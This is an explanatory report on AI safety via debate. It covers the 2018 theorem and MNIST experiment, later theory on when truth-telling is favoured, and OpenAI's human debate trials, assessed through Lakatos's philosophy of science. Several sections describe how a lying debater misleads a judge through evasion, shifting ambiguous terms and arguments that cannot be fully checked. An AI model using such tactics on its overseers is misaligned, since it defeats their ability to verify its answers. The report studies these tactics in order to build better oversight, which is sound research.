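# AI safety via debate, measured against its theory and its experiments

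## The debate game and the question of prediction or accommodation

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer honestly when their human supervisors cannot check the answers themselves. Two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Researchers have since studied mathematically what such a game could achieve in principle and run experiments with human and machine judges.

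People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and a system can learn these by imitation. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but anyone can watch the robot try and judge how well it did, and a system can learn from those judgments. Debate is meant for tasks where people cannot judge the result either, because the answer is too hard to follow or contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Irving and colleagues suggest training a second system to point out the flaw. The flaw may itself be hard to judge, so the first system gets to reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point the human judge can settle.

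### Two answers and a verdict

In the game's simplest form, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

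Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped reading here would give Bob the win. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which favors Alaska. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge's opinion flips for the second time. Because opinions can flip like this, a debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement could change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels sure earlier.

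Alice may not change her answer halfway. If she responds to Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule makes more sense for systems at the end of long training, which should have opened with their best answer, than for friends planning a trip, where it would be absurd. The debaters also leave out most of the subject, including the beaches, the summer temperatures in Alaska and the month of the year. A complete case for either destination would be a huge tree of arguments, replies and further replies, and a debate follows one path from the trunk to a single leaf. If both debaters play well, the path is evidence about the tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were good. The inference depends heavily on that condition, which is where the later problem of obfuscated arguments begins,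 in which a false case contains a few flawed steps that neither debater can find.

Debaters in this game choose their own answers, so both may defend the same one, and neither is assigned to fool the judge. Experimenters, however, usually assign the sides. Irving and colleagues did so in their own small experiment, telling one player to be honest and the other to lie. They thought this was especially useful with human debaters, who might otherwise be inclined to tell the truth. In such experiments, "honest" and "dishonest" refer only to the answer a debater has to defend.

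### A way of training, and something to compare it with

Debate supplies the training signal. A system repeatedly plays against a copy of itself and learns from winning and losing, as the program AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the system can respond to a question with just its opening answer, without a debate or a judge. The hope is that a system which has had to defend its answers many times will open with one it could have defended. It might still rehearse a debate internally to strengthen an answer, but the method does not depend on this.

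Training requires more debates than humans could judge, so Irving and colleagues propose training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. They assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so this model can be less capable than the debaters.

Other researchers use "debate" to mean a different technique, in which several models discuss a question to improve their answer to it. It need not involve a zero-sum game or any training.

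Experiments usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, tries to persuade the judge without an opponent. A consultant recommending Bali can talk about the beaches and never mention the passport. If judges reach the right answer more often after debates than after consultancies, the opponent is presumably helping. But the size of the gap depends on how often the consultants argue for the wrong answer, so the same debates can look much better than one set of consultancies and no better than another. A judge who believes every consultant will be right half the time if half of them argue for the wrong answer, and nine times in ten if only a tenth do.

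### Hard cores and protective belts

Debate's theory has changed more than once since 2018, and its experiments have had mixed results. An admirer would say this is a healthy research programme whose researchers are learning from their mistakes, while a critic would say they are patching the theory. Philosophers of science have long argued about how to tell the two apart, and the most useful vocabulary comes from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of science and mathematics at the London School of Economics.

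Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, a talk for BBC radio, took Newton's physics as a model. Its "hard core" consists of the three laws of mechanics and the law of gravitation. These laws alone don't predict what an astronomer will see. To get a prediction, she also needs a "protective belt" of assumptions, such as the positions and masses of the planets or how the atmosphere bends light. If a planet then turns up in the wrong place, logic requires only that at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, and she is free to choose which to reject. Newtonians kept the core and adjusted the belt, sometimes by supposing that an undiscovered planet was pulling on the one they could see. Thomas Kuhn, the American historian and philosopher of science, called a result that didn't fit the theory an "anomaly", and held that working scientists mostly see it as a failure of their own ingenuity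 rather than of the theory.

Lakatos holds that every programme protects its core in this way, so he judges a programme by what its adjustments achieve. A programme is progressive if its revised theories predict new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it came back on time. A programme is degenerating if its revisions only explain away earlier failures, or if its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially advanced society. When it happened in Russia instead, Marxists came up with an explanation afterwards.

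According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos gave credit for predicting new facts mainly when neither a rival programme nor common opinion would have predicted them. An experimenter who predicts that two opposed advisers will help a judge more than one possibly dishonest adviser may only be predicting what common opinion would expect.

Lakatos also wanted young programmes treated leniently because they may need decades before they predict anything, and debate is only eight years old. His own record supports this leniency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and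 the environmental programme took the lead.

The obvious candidate for debate's hard core is the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The protective belt would then contain the number of rounds, the debaters' abilities, the choice of judge and the kinds of question on which the claim should hold.

### Does it matter which came first?

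Philosophers have never agreed that prediction deserves this much weight. The alternative is accommodation, which means fitting a theory to a fact that is already known. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he reasoned that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have independent grounds for it, and that those grounds, not the timing, make the hypothesis stronger.

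A thought experiment by Patrick Maher suggests, by contrast, that prediction can count for more than accommodation. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results before the first toss, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both have put forward the same hypothesis, yet most people would trust only the second person about the last toss, because someone who can do that probably has a method. But building a hypothesis from the data is sometimes harmless. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives the example of averaging a class's test scores and then asserting that the class has that average. The data support this assertion almost as strongly as possible, even though it was derived from them.

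Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, argues that whether a fact fully supports a theory depends on whether the theorist needed it to build the theory, not on which came first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* illustrates this with the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of each colour. A physicist can shine sodium light through two slits, measure the bright and dark fringes and work out the wavelength from them. The completed theory fits the fringes, but a different spacing would just have led to a different wavelength, so the fit counts as evidence only if there are separate reasons to think that light is a wave. By contrast, Copernicus's idea that the Earth travels round the sun and periodically passes other planets directly explains why planets sometimes seem to drift backwards across the sky, with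 nothing to adjust. Astronomers knew of this drift long before Copernicus, but for Worrall it still supports Copernicus's theory fully.

For debate, then, the question is how the rules were designed rather than when the results came in. If researchers change the rules because judges kept falling for a particular trick, and judges then stop falling for it, the improvement is a case of accommodation, like the sodium fringes. The result would be more impressive if the new rules also defeated a trick that nobody had in mind when writing them.

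Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the danger of accommodation to noise. Measurements contain errors, so a good theory should not fit them perfectly. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the errors as well, which statisticians call overfitting, and it will then do badly on new data. Hitchcock and Sober make use of a score from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

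log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

Here M is a model with some parameters left open, L(M) is the version of it that fits the data best, and k is the number of those parameters. The score goes up with the quality of the fit and loses one point for every parameter. Hitchcock and Sober then imagine two scientists. Penny Predictor builds her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she builds hers. If an outsider can compute both scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. If the outsider does not know the theories or how the two scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober tentatively conclude that accommodation is a bad method only when it includes no guard against overfitting.

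Researchers running a debate experiment can adjust the number of rounds, the length of the speeches, the wording of the judge's instructions, and the choice of questions and models. Someone who tries enough combinations will probably find one in which debate wins. No one can compute an Akaike score for such a search, so predicting the result in advance or repeating it on new questions offers some protection, though not complete protection. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén 2025) argues that accommodation can be safer than prediction, because data that came before the theory are less likely to have been manipulated by someone with a prediction to defend.

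### Writing the exception into the theorem

Much of the work on debate consists of theorems, beginning with the 2018 result that ideal play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. Nobody expects a theorem to forecast an experiment, but someone can find a case that the theorem should have covered and doesn't. Lakatos studied such counterexamples before he turned to physics.

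Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The conjecture is that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2 (for a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2). The teacher offers a proof that treats the solid as a hollow rubber skin. The teacher cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat on the blackboard. With one face gone, the total for the flat network should be 1. The teacher then draws diagonals until the network consists only of triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. Next the teacher removes the triangles one at a time, which doesn't change the total either, until a single triangle is left, for which the total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

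A square picture frame with mitred joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 0. The proof fails at the stretching step, because a rubber picture frame with one face missing will not lie flat unless it tears. The teacher had presented the stretching as something one can simply do, but it was an assumption about the shape of the solid. A stubborn defender could say that picture frames are not really polyhedra, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. It is better to write the assumption into the theorem. The theorem then applies only to solids whose surface does stretch flat once a face is removed, but mathematicians know what it depends on.

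As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lakatos observes, each new condition removes some of a theorem's content, and a mathematician who keeps adding conditions will be left with the statement that the formula holds for all solids for which it holds. A theorem about debate could likewise be reduced to the claim that honesty wins whenever nothing prevents it from winning, which would be irrefutable and useless. So when such a theorem gains a condition after a counterexample, it helps to ask whether anyone could tell if a real question meets that condition.

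Lakatos had another complaint about programmes that do not try to predict observations. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had set out to show how facts support scientific theories. In Lakatos's view, he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn, solving problems that his own earlier solutions had created.

### Where the yardstick fits badly

Debate is partly engineering, and engineers are expected to revise a design when a test reveals a fault. If a bridge wobbles in a wind tunnel and its designer stiffens it, it would be odd to complain that her original drawings did not predict the wobble. Irving and colleagues wrote at the outset that experiments must determine, in each setting, whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is hardly how people treat a hard core they have decided to protect from refutation. Calling the claim a hard core is an interpretation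 that Irving and colleagues might reject.

The engineer's defence is weaker for a safety method such as debate, because it depends on noticing failures. A bridge designer can see the bridge wobble, but debate is meant for questions where the supervisor cannot see whether the answer is right, so a failure may go unnoticed. Researchers who have been surprised by each failure so far have little reason to think they would foresee one they cannot observe. It therefore matters whether they predicted the earlier failures, even if nobody is to blame for revising a design.

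The rest of this report uses four labels for results, which are its own and do not come from Lakatos or the other philosophers. A result is *predicted* if someone stated or clearly implied it beforehand, *left open* if someone had named it beforehand as an open question, and *contradicted* if it goes against a hope that someone had stated. It is *accommodated* if researchers absorbed it afterwards by changing the protocol, the claim or the test. For example, if the designers hoped that speaking order would not matter, but judges favour whoever speaks last, the result contradicts that hope. If the designers then have both debaters submit their closing statements at the same time, they have accommodated the result, and they cannot also count the disappearance of the bias as a prediction.

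The label *left open* needs the most care. Raising the right question in advance deserves some credit, but it is much easier than answering it, and a paper that lists enough worries will have mentioned nearly everything that later goes wrong.

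## What the 2018 paper proved, hoped for and left open

Irving and colleagues combined a theorem with some hopes about how real debates would go and a long list of reasons those hopes might be wrong. The theorem is about idealised players, so no experiment can refute it. Experiments can test only the hopes and the worries, and a later result gets a different label depending on whether it matches a hope or a worry.

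### From checking an answer to judging a game

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A computer works in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where a computer can check a proof of a yes answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. For example, a very large sudoku may take a long time to solve, but a finished one is easy to check.

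Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. A judge who answers a question q without help computes H(q) and can settle only problems in P. If a stronger system supplies a proof x for the judge to check, the answer is yes when there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1, and this covers NP. Now a second system gets to reply. Alice chooses x to get a yes and Bob chooses y to get a no, so Alice can be sure of winning only if

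∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". Alice gets the "there is" because she needs only one good move. Bob gets the "for all" because her move has to survive anything he might reply. Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀, and complexity theorists expect each addition to bring harder problems within the judge's reach. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

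That last step rests on a 1973 result by Stockmeyer and Meyer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, they showed that deciding whether a long alternating formula is true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Such a formula can also be treated as a game between a Verifier, who sets the "there is" variables, and a Falsifier, who sets the others. In "for all x there is a y such that x or y is true", the Verifier wins by making y true. If the formula continues "and for all z, z is true", the Falsifier wins by making z false. Irving and colleagues' own proof is therefore two sentences long and cites a textbook. Their contribution was the idea of training AI systems with the game, so the theorem was not a risky prediction like Halley's prediction about his comet.

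Goldberg's Oxford lecture slides, *Computational Complexity; slides 9, HT 2022 PSPACE-complete problems, alternating TMs* (2022), give a proof that helps show why the game is so powerful. Suppose Alice claims a program with a small memory will answer "yes" within 2^t steps. She writes down what the memory will contain at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half of the run he disputes. They repeat this t times, until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The run may be exponentially long, but the debate needs only polynomially many rounds, and each midpoint is short because the memory is small. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any debate of polynomial length by exploring the possible exchanges one at a time, reusing the same memory. Debate therefore decides exactly the problems in PSPACE.

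Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, or even larger than P. Debate therefore might not let the judge settle any question that the judge couldn't settle alone, although complexity theorists widely believe that it does.

### Cornering a liar in seven halvings

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. There are 31 primes up to 128, of which 18 are no larger than 64 and the other 13 lie above it. Suppose Alice claims that there are 32. Bob asks her for the number up to 64, and she now has to put the extra prime somewhere. If she gives the correct 18, she commits herself to 14 in the upper half, where there are only 13. Bob disputes that half, Alice splits it again, and so on. One way the debate could go is this:

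| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True number of primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 128 | 32 | 31 |
| 65 to 128 | 14 | 13 |
| 97 to 128 | 8 | 7 |
| 113 to 128 | 3 | 2 |
| 121 to 128 | 2 | 1 |
| 121 to 124 | 1 | 0 |
| 121 to 122 | 1 | 0 |
| 121 | 1 | 0 |

After seven halvings, Alice has to maintain that 121 is prime. The judge finds that it is 11 × 11, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime in a different range, but she could not have removed it, because two correct counts cannot add up to a wrong total. If she had said 31 at the start, she could have answered truthfully whichever half Bob disputed, and the check of the last number would have supported her. The judge only has to add and subtract, then test one number.

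The number of halvings grows very slowly. For primes of up to a thousand bits, a debate takes a thousand halvings, while the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^500 steps to count the primes. But the debaters still have to do the counting. Bob can pick the false half only if he knows how many primes each half contains, and an honest Alice needs the same knowledge to give midpoints she can defend. The theorem assumes both have unlimited computing power.

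Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They also acknowledge that their model assumes a judge who has limited ability but makes no errors. The theorem gives a reason to think that a weak judge need not hold back a strong system if the debaters can find the best moves. Later work at OpenAI found that the guarantee can fail when the debaters have limited computing power.

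### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, returned to the theorem and asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, taken from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must look at to decide correctly. For a question of n bits, they show that a number proportional to log n is enough for exactly the problems that efficient debates can settle. (The class in question is PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger version of PSPACE in which the judge also gets some fixed advice for each length of question.)

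The proof uses a method called cross-examination. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one step he considers wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. If the judging program is a circuit of m logic gates, the pointer takes log₂ m bits, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in total.

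Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the judge needs about 20 queries for a question of a million bits, however hard the problem. They also prove that a question of n bits needs at least log₂ n queries if every bit matters, which is about 20 for a million bits, so a judge can hardly do better. Letting the judge make random choices saves at most a few queries. But 20 is a best case, because the total depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit has n² gates, their formula gives about 43 queries, which is still very few.

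In section 5.2 of the 2018 paper, on whether people would be able to follow a debate, Irving and colleagues noted that debate remains just as powerful in theory if the judge can see only a few neighbouring statements at a time. The 2026 theorem gives an exact count, in bits, of how much the judge needs to see. Like the 2018 paper, it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, although other theorems had by then dropped that assumption. The number of bits is also a poor guide to how much time a person needs when each statement is hard to understand, and there is no circuit diagram of a human judge from which Alice could write out the steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters and opaque judges among their open problems, along with whether the judge can see as little in debates between real language models.

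### Four hopes

Irving and colleagues first hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is their central claim. If it is, they hope for three further things. One is that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Being convincing should then mean finding points that the opponent missed rather than "misleading salesmanship".

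Irving and colleagues also hoped that self-play would find such an equilibrium, or come close, and stay there. Self-play had recently produced superhuman players of Go and chess, but they knew of no theory explaining why it should converge.

The remaining hope is that a system trained by debate will be about as capable as one trained without any safety measures, since developers might otherwise choose the less safe system. Irving and colleagues point out that debate doesn't restrict the design of the neural network, and that looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think. But a debater must use some of its capacity for debating, and human judgments are slow and expensive compared with a simulated environment.

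Irving and colleagues had some informal evidence for the central claim from games they played among themselves. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who cannot see it has to decide which it is. The debaters may say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they continue until they disagree about a pixel that she can reveal. Irving and colleagues reported that the honest player tended to win. To be fair to the liar, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because inventing a detailed lie takes a lot of effort. But people find that hard for reasons that may not apply to an AI system, so the games are weak evidence about machines.

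### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The paper's one formal experiment uses images instead of language. They come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge is a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained beforehand to recognise a digit from a few pixels chosen at random from the pen stroke. It is right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four.

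In the debate, both players see the whole image, but the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. One player argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels of the pen stroke, three each in the longer game and two each in the shorter. The player whose digit then gets the higher score from the judge wins. This is an early case of information asymmetry, an experimental design in which debaters see material the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues used it because they wanted debaters who could think better than the judge, and these were hard to find in 2018.

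The main version requires precommitment: the liar must name a wrong digit before either player reveals a pixel, and stick to it. The program plays a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counts the image as a loss for the honest player if any lie succeeds. Without precommitment, the liar wins if the judge chooses any wrong digit.

| Pixels | Judge alone | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
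|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The fairest comparison is between the judge alone and debates without precommitment, because in both columns the judge has to choose among all ten digits. Debate adds 15.0 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Precommitment raises accuracy much further because the honest player can then choose pixels to refute one particular lie, while without it the same few pixels have to rule out all nine wrong digits. This fits what Irving and colleagues say about the holiday debate, where a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway loses.

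When the liar wins, the false digit is usually an 8 or a 9. For example, a 5 can pass for an 8 if the liar picks the right parts of the stroke. Irving and colleagues suspect that their rules cause this, because players can reveal only pixels from the stroke. Otherwise, an honest player could easily show that a digit is not an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have part of its stroke.

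The experiment supports the central claim, but in a favourable setting where debaters cannot lie about a pixel. The debaters are also close to perfect, because they are search programs that try 10,000 continuations before each move and can check each one with the judge. They do not learn, so their success is not evidence that self-play would find honest strategies. Irving and colleagues also report no comparison with a single adviser, honest or otherwise, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from having an opponent and how much from having an honest player pick informative pixels.

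### The worries, by section

Section 5 of the paper has ten numbered worries, and section 6 adds more while discussing variants of the game. Six of these worries matter most for later work.

Section 5.1 is about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have to rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues take the theorem to indicate that above some threshold of judge skill, only the debaters' abilities limit debate. They do not know whether people are above that threshold. The theorem offers little help with this question because it assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. A defender of debate could also explain away nearly any bad result by saying that the judges fell below the threshold. Measuring the judges' skill separately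 would guard against this, and Irving and colleagues cite psychologists who could partly predict belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

Section 5.3 covers arguments that even an unbiased judge may be unable to handle. A debate follows a single line of argument, but many conclusions rest on several pieces of weak evidence taken together. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the weights of the pieces simply add up, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works otherwise. Good arguments may also depend on informal concepts that the judge does not understand and that nobody can reduce to mechanical rules.

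Two other worries concern training. The theorem describes perfect play, which no real system will achieve, so section 5.5 discusses play near the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters there will sometimes overlook arguments but not deliberately mislead the judge, and they admit that this is "far from a solid argument". Section 5.6 describes a cycle that could prevent training from converging. Both debaters become honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while.

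"AI safety via debate" shows in section 5.9 that the halving method fails for simulations that involve chance. Suppose the question is how a hundred tosses of a fair coin typically turn out, and Alice answers that all of them come up heads. Bob can dispute either half at each step, but the debate will always end at a single toss that came up heads, which is plausible even though the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 2^100. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game. They left a better protocol as an open problem, and the first revision of the theory, in 2023, dealt with random judgments of this kind.

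Section 6.1 is about unequal debaters. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute. Self-play avoids this problem during training because both debaters are copies of one system. The order of speaking can still favour one of them, so Irving and colleagues suggest remedies such as simultaneous statements, or two debates with the order reversed. In their own experiment, with four pixels and no precommitment, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving second and 51.0% when moving first. With precommitment, the difference shrank to about three points.

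The worries about chance and unequal debaters come closest to predictions. In section 5.9 Irving and colleagues say which protocol fails and how a liar would exploit it, and in 6.1 they say what a large difference in strength might allow. If an experiment finds that a strong debater can mislead the judge when the opponent is weak, we can reasonably say the paper predicted it. The other four worries are mainly questions, with no estimate of how likely or serious the problems are, so results that answer them belong under *left open*.

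### How perfect debaters can still mislead a perfect reasoner

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, looked for failures that do not depend on a biased judge or clumsy debaters. They study feature debate, a generalised version of the pixel game. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Each debater may truthfully reveal N features. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on each revealed feature, but ignores the fact that a debater chose to reveal it. Each debater does better the closer the judge's final belief is to their answer.

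If the answer depends on no more than N features, the debate gives the true answer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. For example, two debaters might argue over whether ten covered coins all show heads, with nine turns each. All ten do show heads, but the honest debater can uncover only nine, and the liar uses every turn to uncover coins from another pile. If the judge knows that the ten coins are heavily weighted towards tails, the one left covered is enough to make "no" look almost certain. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

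The same coins can make a debate unstable. Suppose the question is whether the number of heads is odd. With fair coins, a judge who has seen nine of the ten still gives each answer a 50% chance. With coins weighted towards tails, the judge expects no more heads, so each new head reverses a confident opinion, and the verdict depends on when the debate stops. Section 5.7 of the 2018 paper mentions these swings as a sign that debate isn't working. A liar can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater then needs a turn, or several in harder cases, to explain the solution.

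Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if the outcome changes a lot when the debaters swap speaking order, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. In their model, the possible error is always at least half the gap between the two outcomes. The MNIST results loosely fit this, since speaking order mattered most in the version where the honest player did worst.

The test does not catch every failure, though, as one can see from debates that Kovařík and Carey otherwise find well behaved. These are debates where each argument is independent evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. If the judge expresses beliefs as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour), the arguments simply add up:

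final log-odds = prior log-odds + N strongest arguments for − N strongest arguments against

Suppose the judge starts undecided, at 0, with three arguments for a claim worth 2 each and a hundred arguments against it worth 0.1 each. Together they total 6 − 10 = −4, which makes the claim about 2% likely. In a debate with three arguments per side, the arguments the judge hears total 6 − 0.3 = 5.7, which leaves the judge more than 99% sure that the claim is true. The order of speaking makes no difference here, so the warning sign would never appear.

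Kovařík and Carey's debaters can only reveal features, which partly explains why these results are less favourable to debate than the 2018 theorem. If the primality of each number counts as one feature, the number of primes up to 128 depends on 128 features. A feature debate could need 128 rounds to get it right, whereas the prime debate takes only seven halvings of the range. The prime debate is shorter because Alice commits to claims about whole ranges of numbers, which Bob can attack. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are critical to debate's success, but leave them to future models. Those claims worked in the prime debate because Bob could count the primes in a range of any size.

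## Human debates at OpenAI and the obfuscated arguments problem

In 2019, AI systems could not yet argue in ordinary language well enough to test claims like Alice's on them. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed that people play both debaters and the judge until the systems improved enough. Designers of computer interfaces already used a similar method called "Wizard of Oz", in which a person secretly does the work of a machine that doesn't exist yet. In the proposed experiments, participants would know that the debaters were human, and no machine learning would be needed.

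Irving and Askell wanted to know whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. If an experimenter picks debaters at random, honesty might win only because nobody has practised lying. The task must have a true answer that the experimenter knows and a plausible false one. The debaters must know more than the judge, who still needs some facts to check, but they should not be able to write out a complete proof within the word limit. The task also shouldn't let the honest side win just because people are bad at lying, which was a weakness of the one-pixel game about cats and dogs.

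OpenAI staff had already tried a few debates between experts. In one, on theoretical computer science, even the layperson who sat with the debaters believed the liar, because the layperson had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. The experimenters then let the judge ask questions throughout. In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a hard logic problem, every judge picked the honest debater, though one successful debate is weak evidence that the change worked.

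Irving and Askell also argue that a negative result from such experiments may be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expect alignment to get harder as systems become more capable. If a trick works for a human liar, a stronger AI system can probably use it too, but that system may also get past rules that stop human liars.

### Physics puzzles and lay judges

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the debates that their team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. Debaters who understood physics argued before judges who did not. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended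 a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

At first the debaters wrote free-form statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare their accuracy with that of judges who had seen no arguments and judges who had read a single explanation of a right or wrong answer, which is close to consultancy. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to careful judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still failed too often, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

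Barnes and colleagues then stopped making statistical comparisons. They ran debates among themselves, looked for what went wrong, added a rule and ran more debates. This is a quick way to improve a design, but every resulting rule is an accommodation of failures already seen. The method also produces descriptions of failures rather than accuracy figures, so it is hard to say how much each rule helped.

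### A rule for each trick

The liar's simplest trick was to evade questions. In one debate about the iceberg puzzle, a debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The liar pretended not to understand the question and asked another one. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and the liar could steer the conversation away from the weak parts of the case.

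Barnes and colleagues responded with structured debate. In each round, both debaters simultaneously make a short argument of two to four claims, then object to each other's arguments. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate on the final round, by which point the dispute should be narrow. Because both debaters write at the same time, as Irving and colleagues had suggested, a liar cannot speak first and set the terms of the discussion.

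A liar can still make several true claims that together suggest something false. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano therefore add to every round the question of which answer is better given the claims made so far. If the liar's claims are true but don't support the conclusion, the honest debater can focus the debate on that question. The debaters also compare answers instead of arguing about whether a sentence is true, which avoids disputes over sentences such as "The King of France is bald."

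Ambiguity was harder to deal with. One liar argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The liar could switch to whichever meaning the honest debater wasn't attacking. Explaining this in only 250 characters to someone who has never thought about displacement is difficult. The judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because the honest debater will sometimes be ambiguous too.

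The remedy was cross-examination, which suits machines better than people because a machine debater can be copied. The program saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant, for example whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has no information about which claim is now under attack, so it cannot choose the meaning that protects that claim. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks the claim that the answer makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

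Because nobody can save a copy of a person, the human debaters went back to the earlier statement whenever an answer surprised the opponent and replayed the debate from there. This works only if they act in good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. Barnes and colleagues also considered teams of two, in which a partner who has seen only the early part of the debate answers the question.

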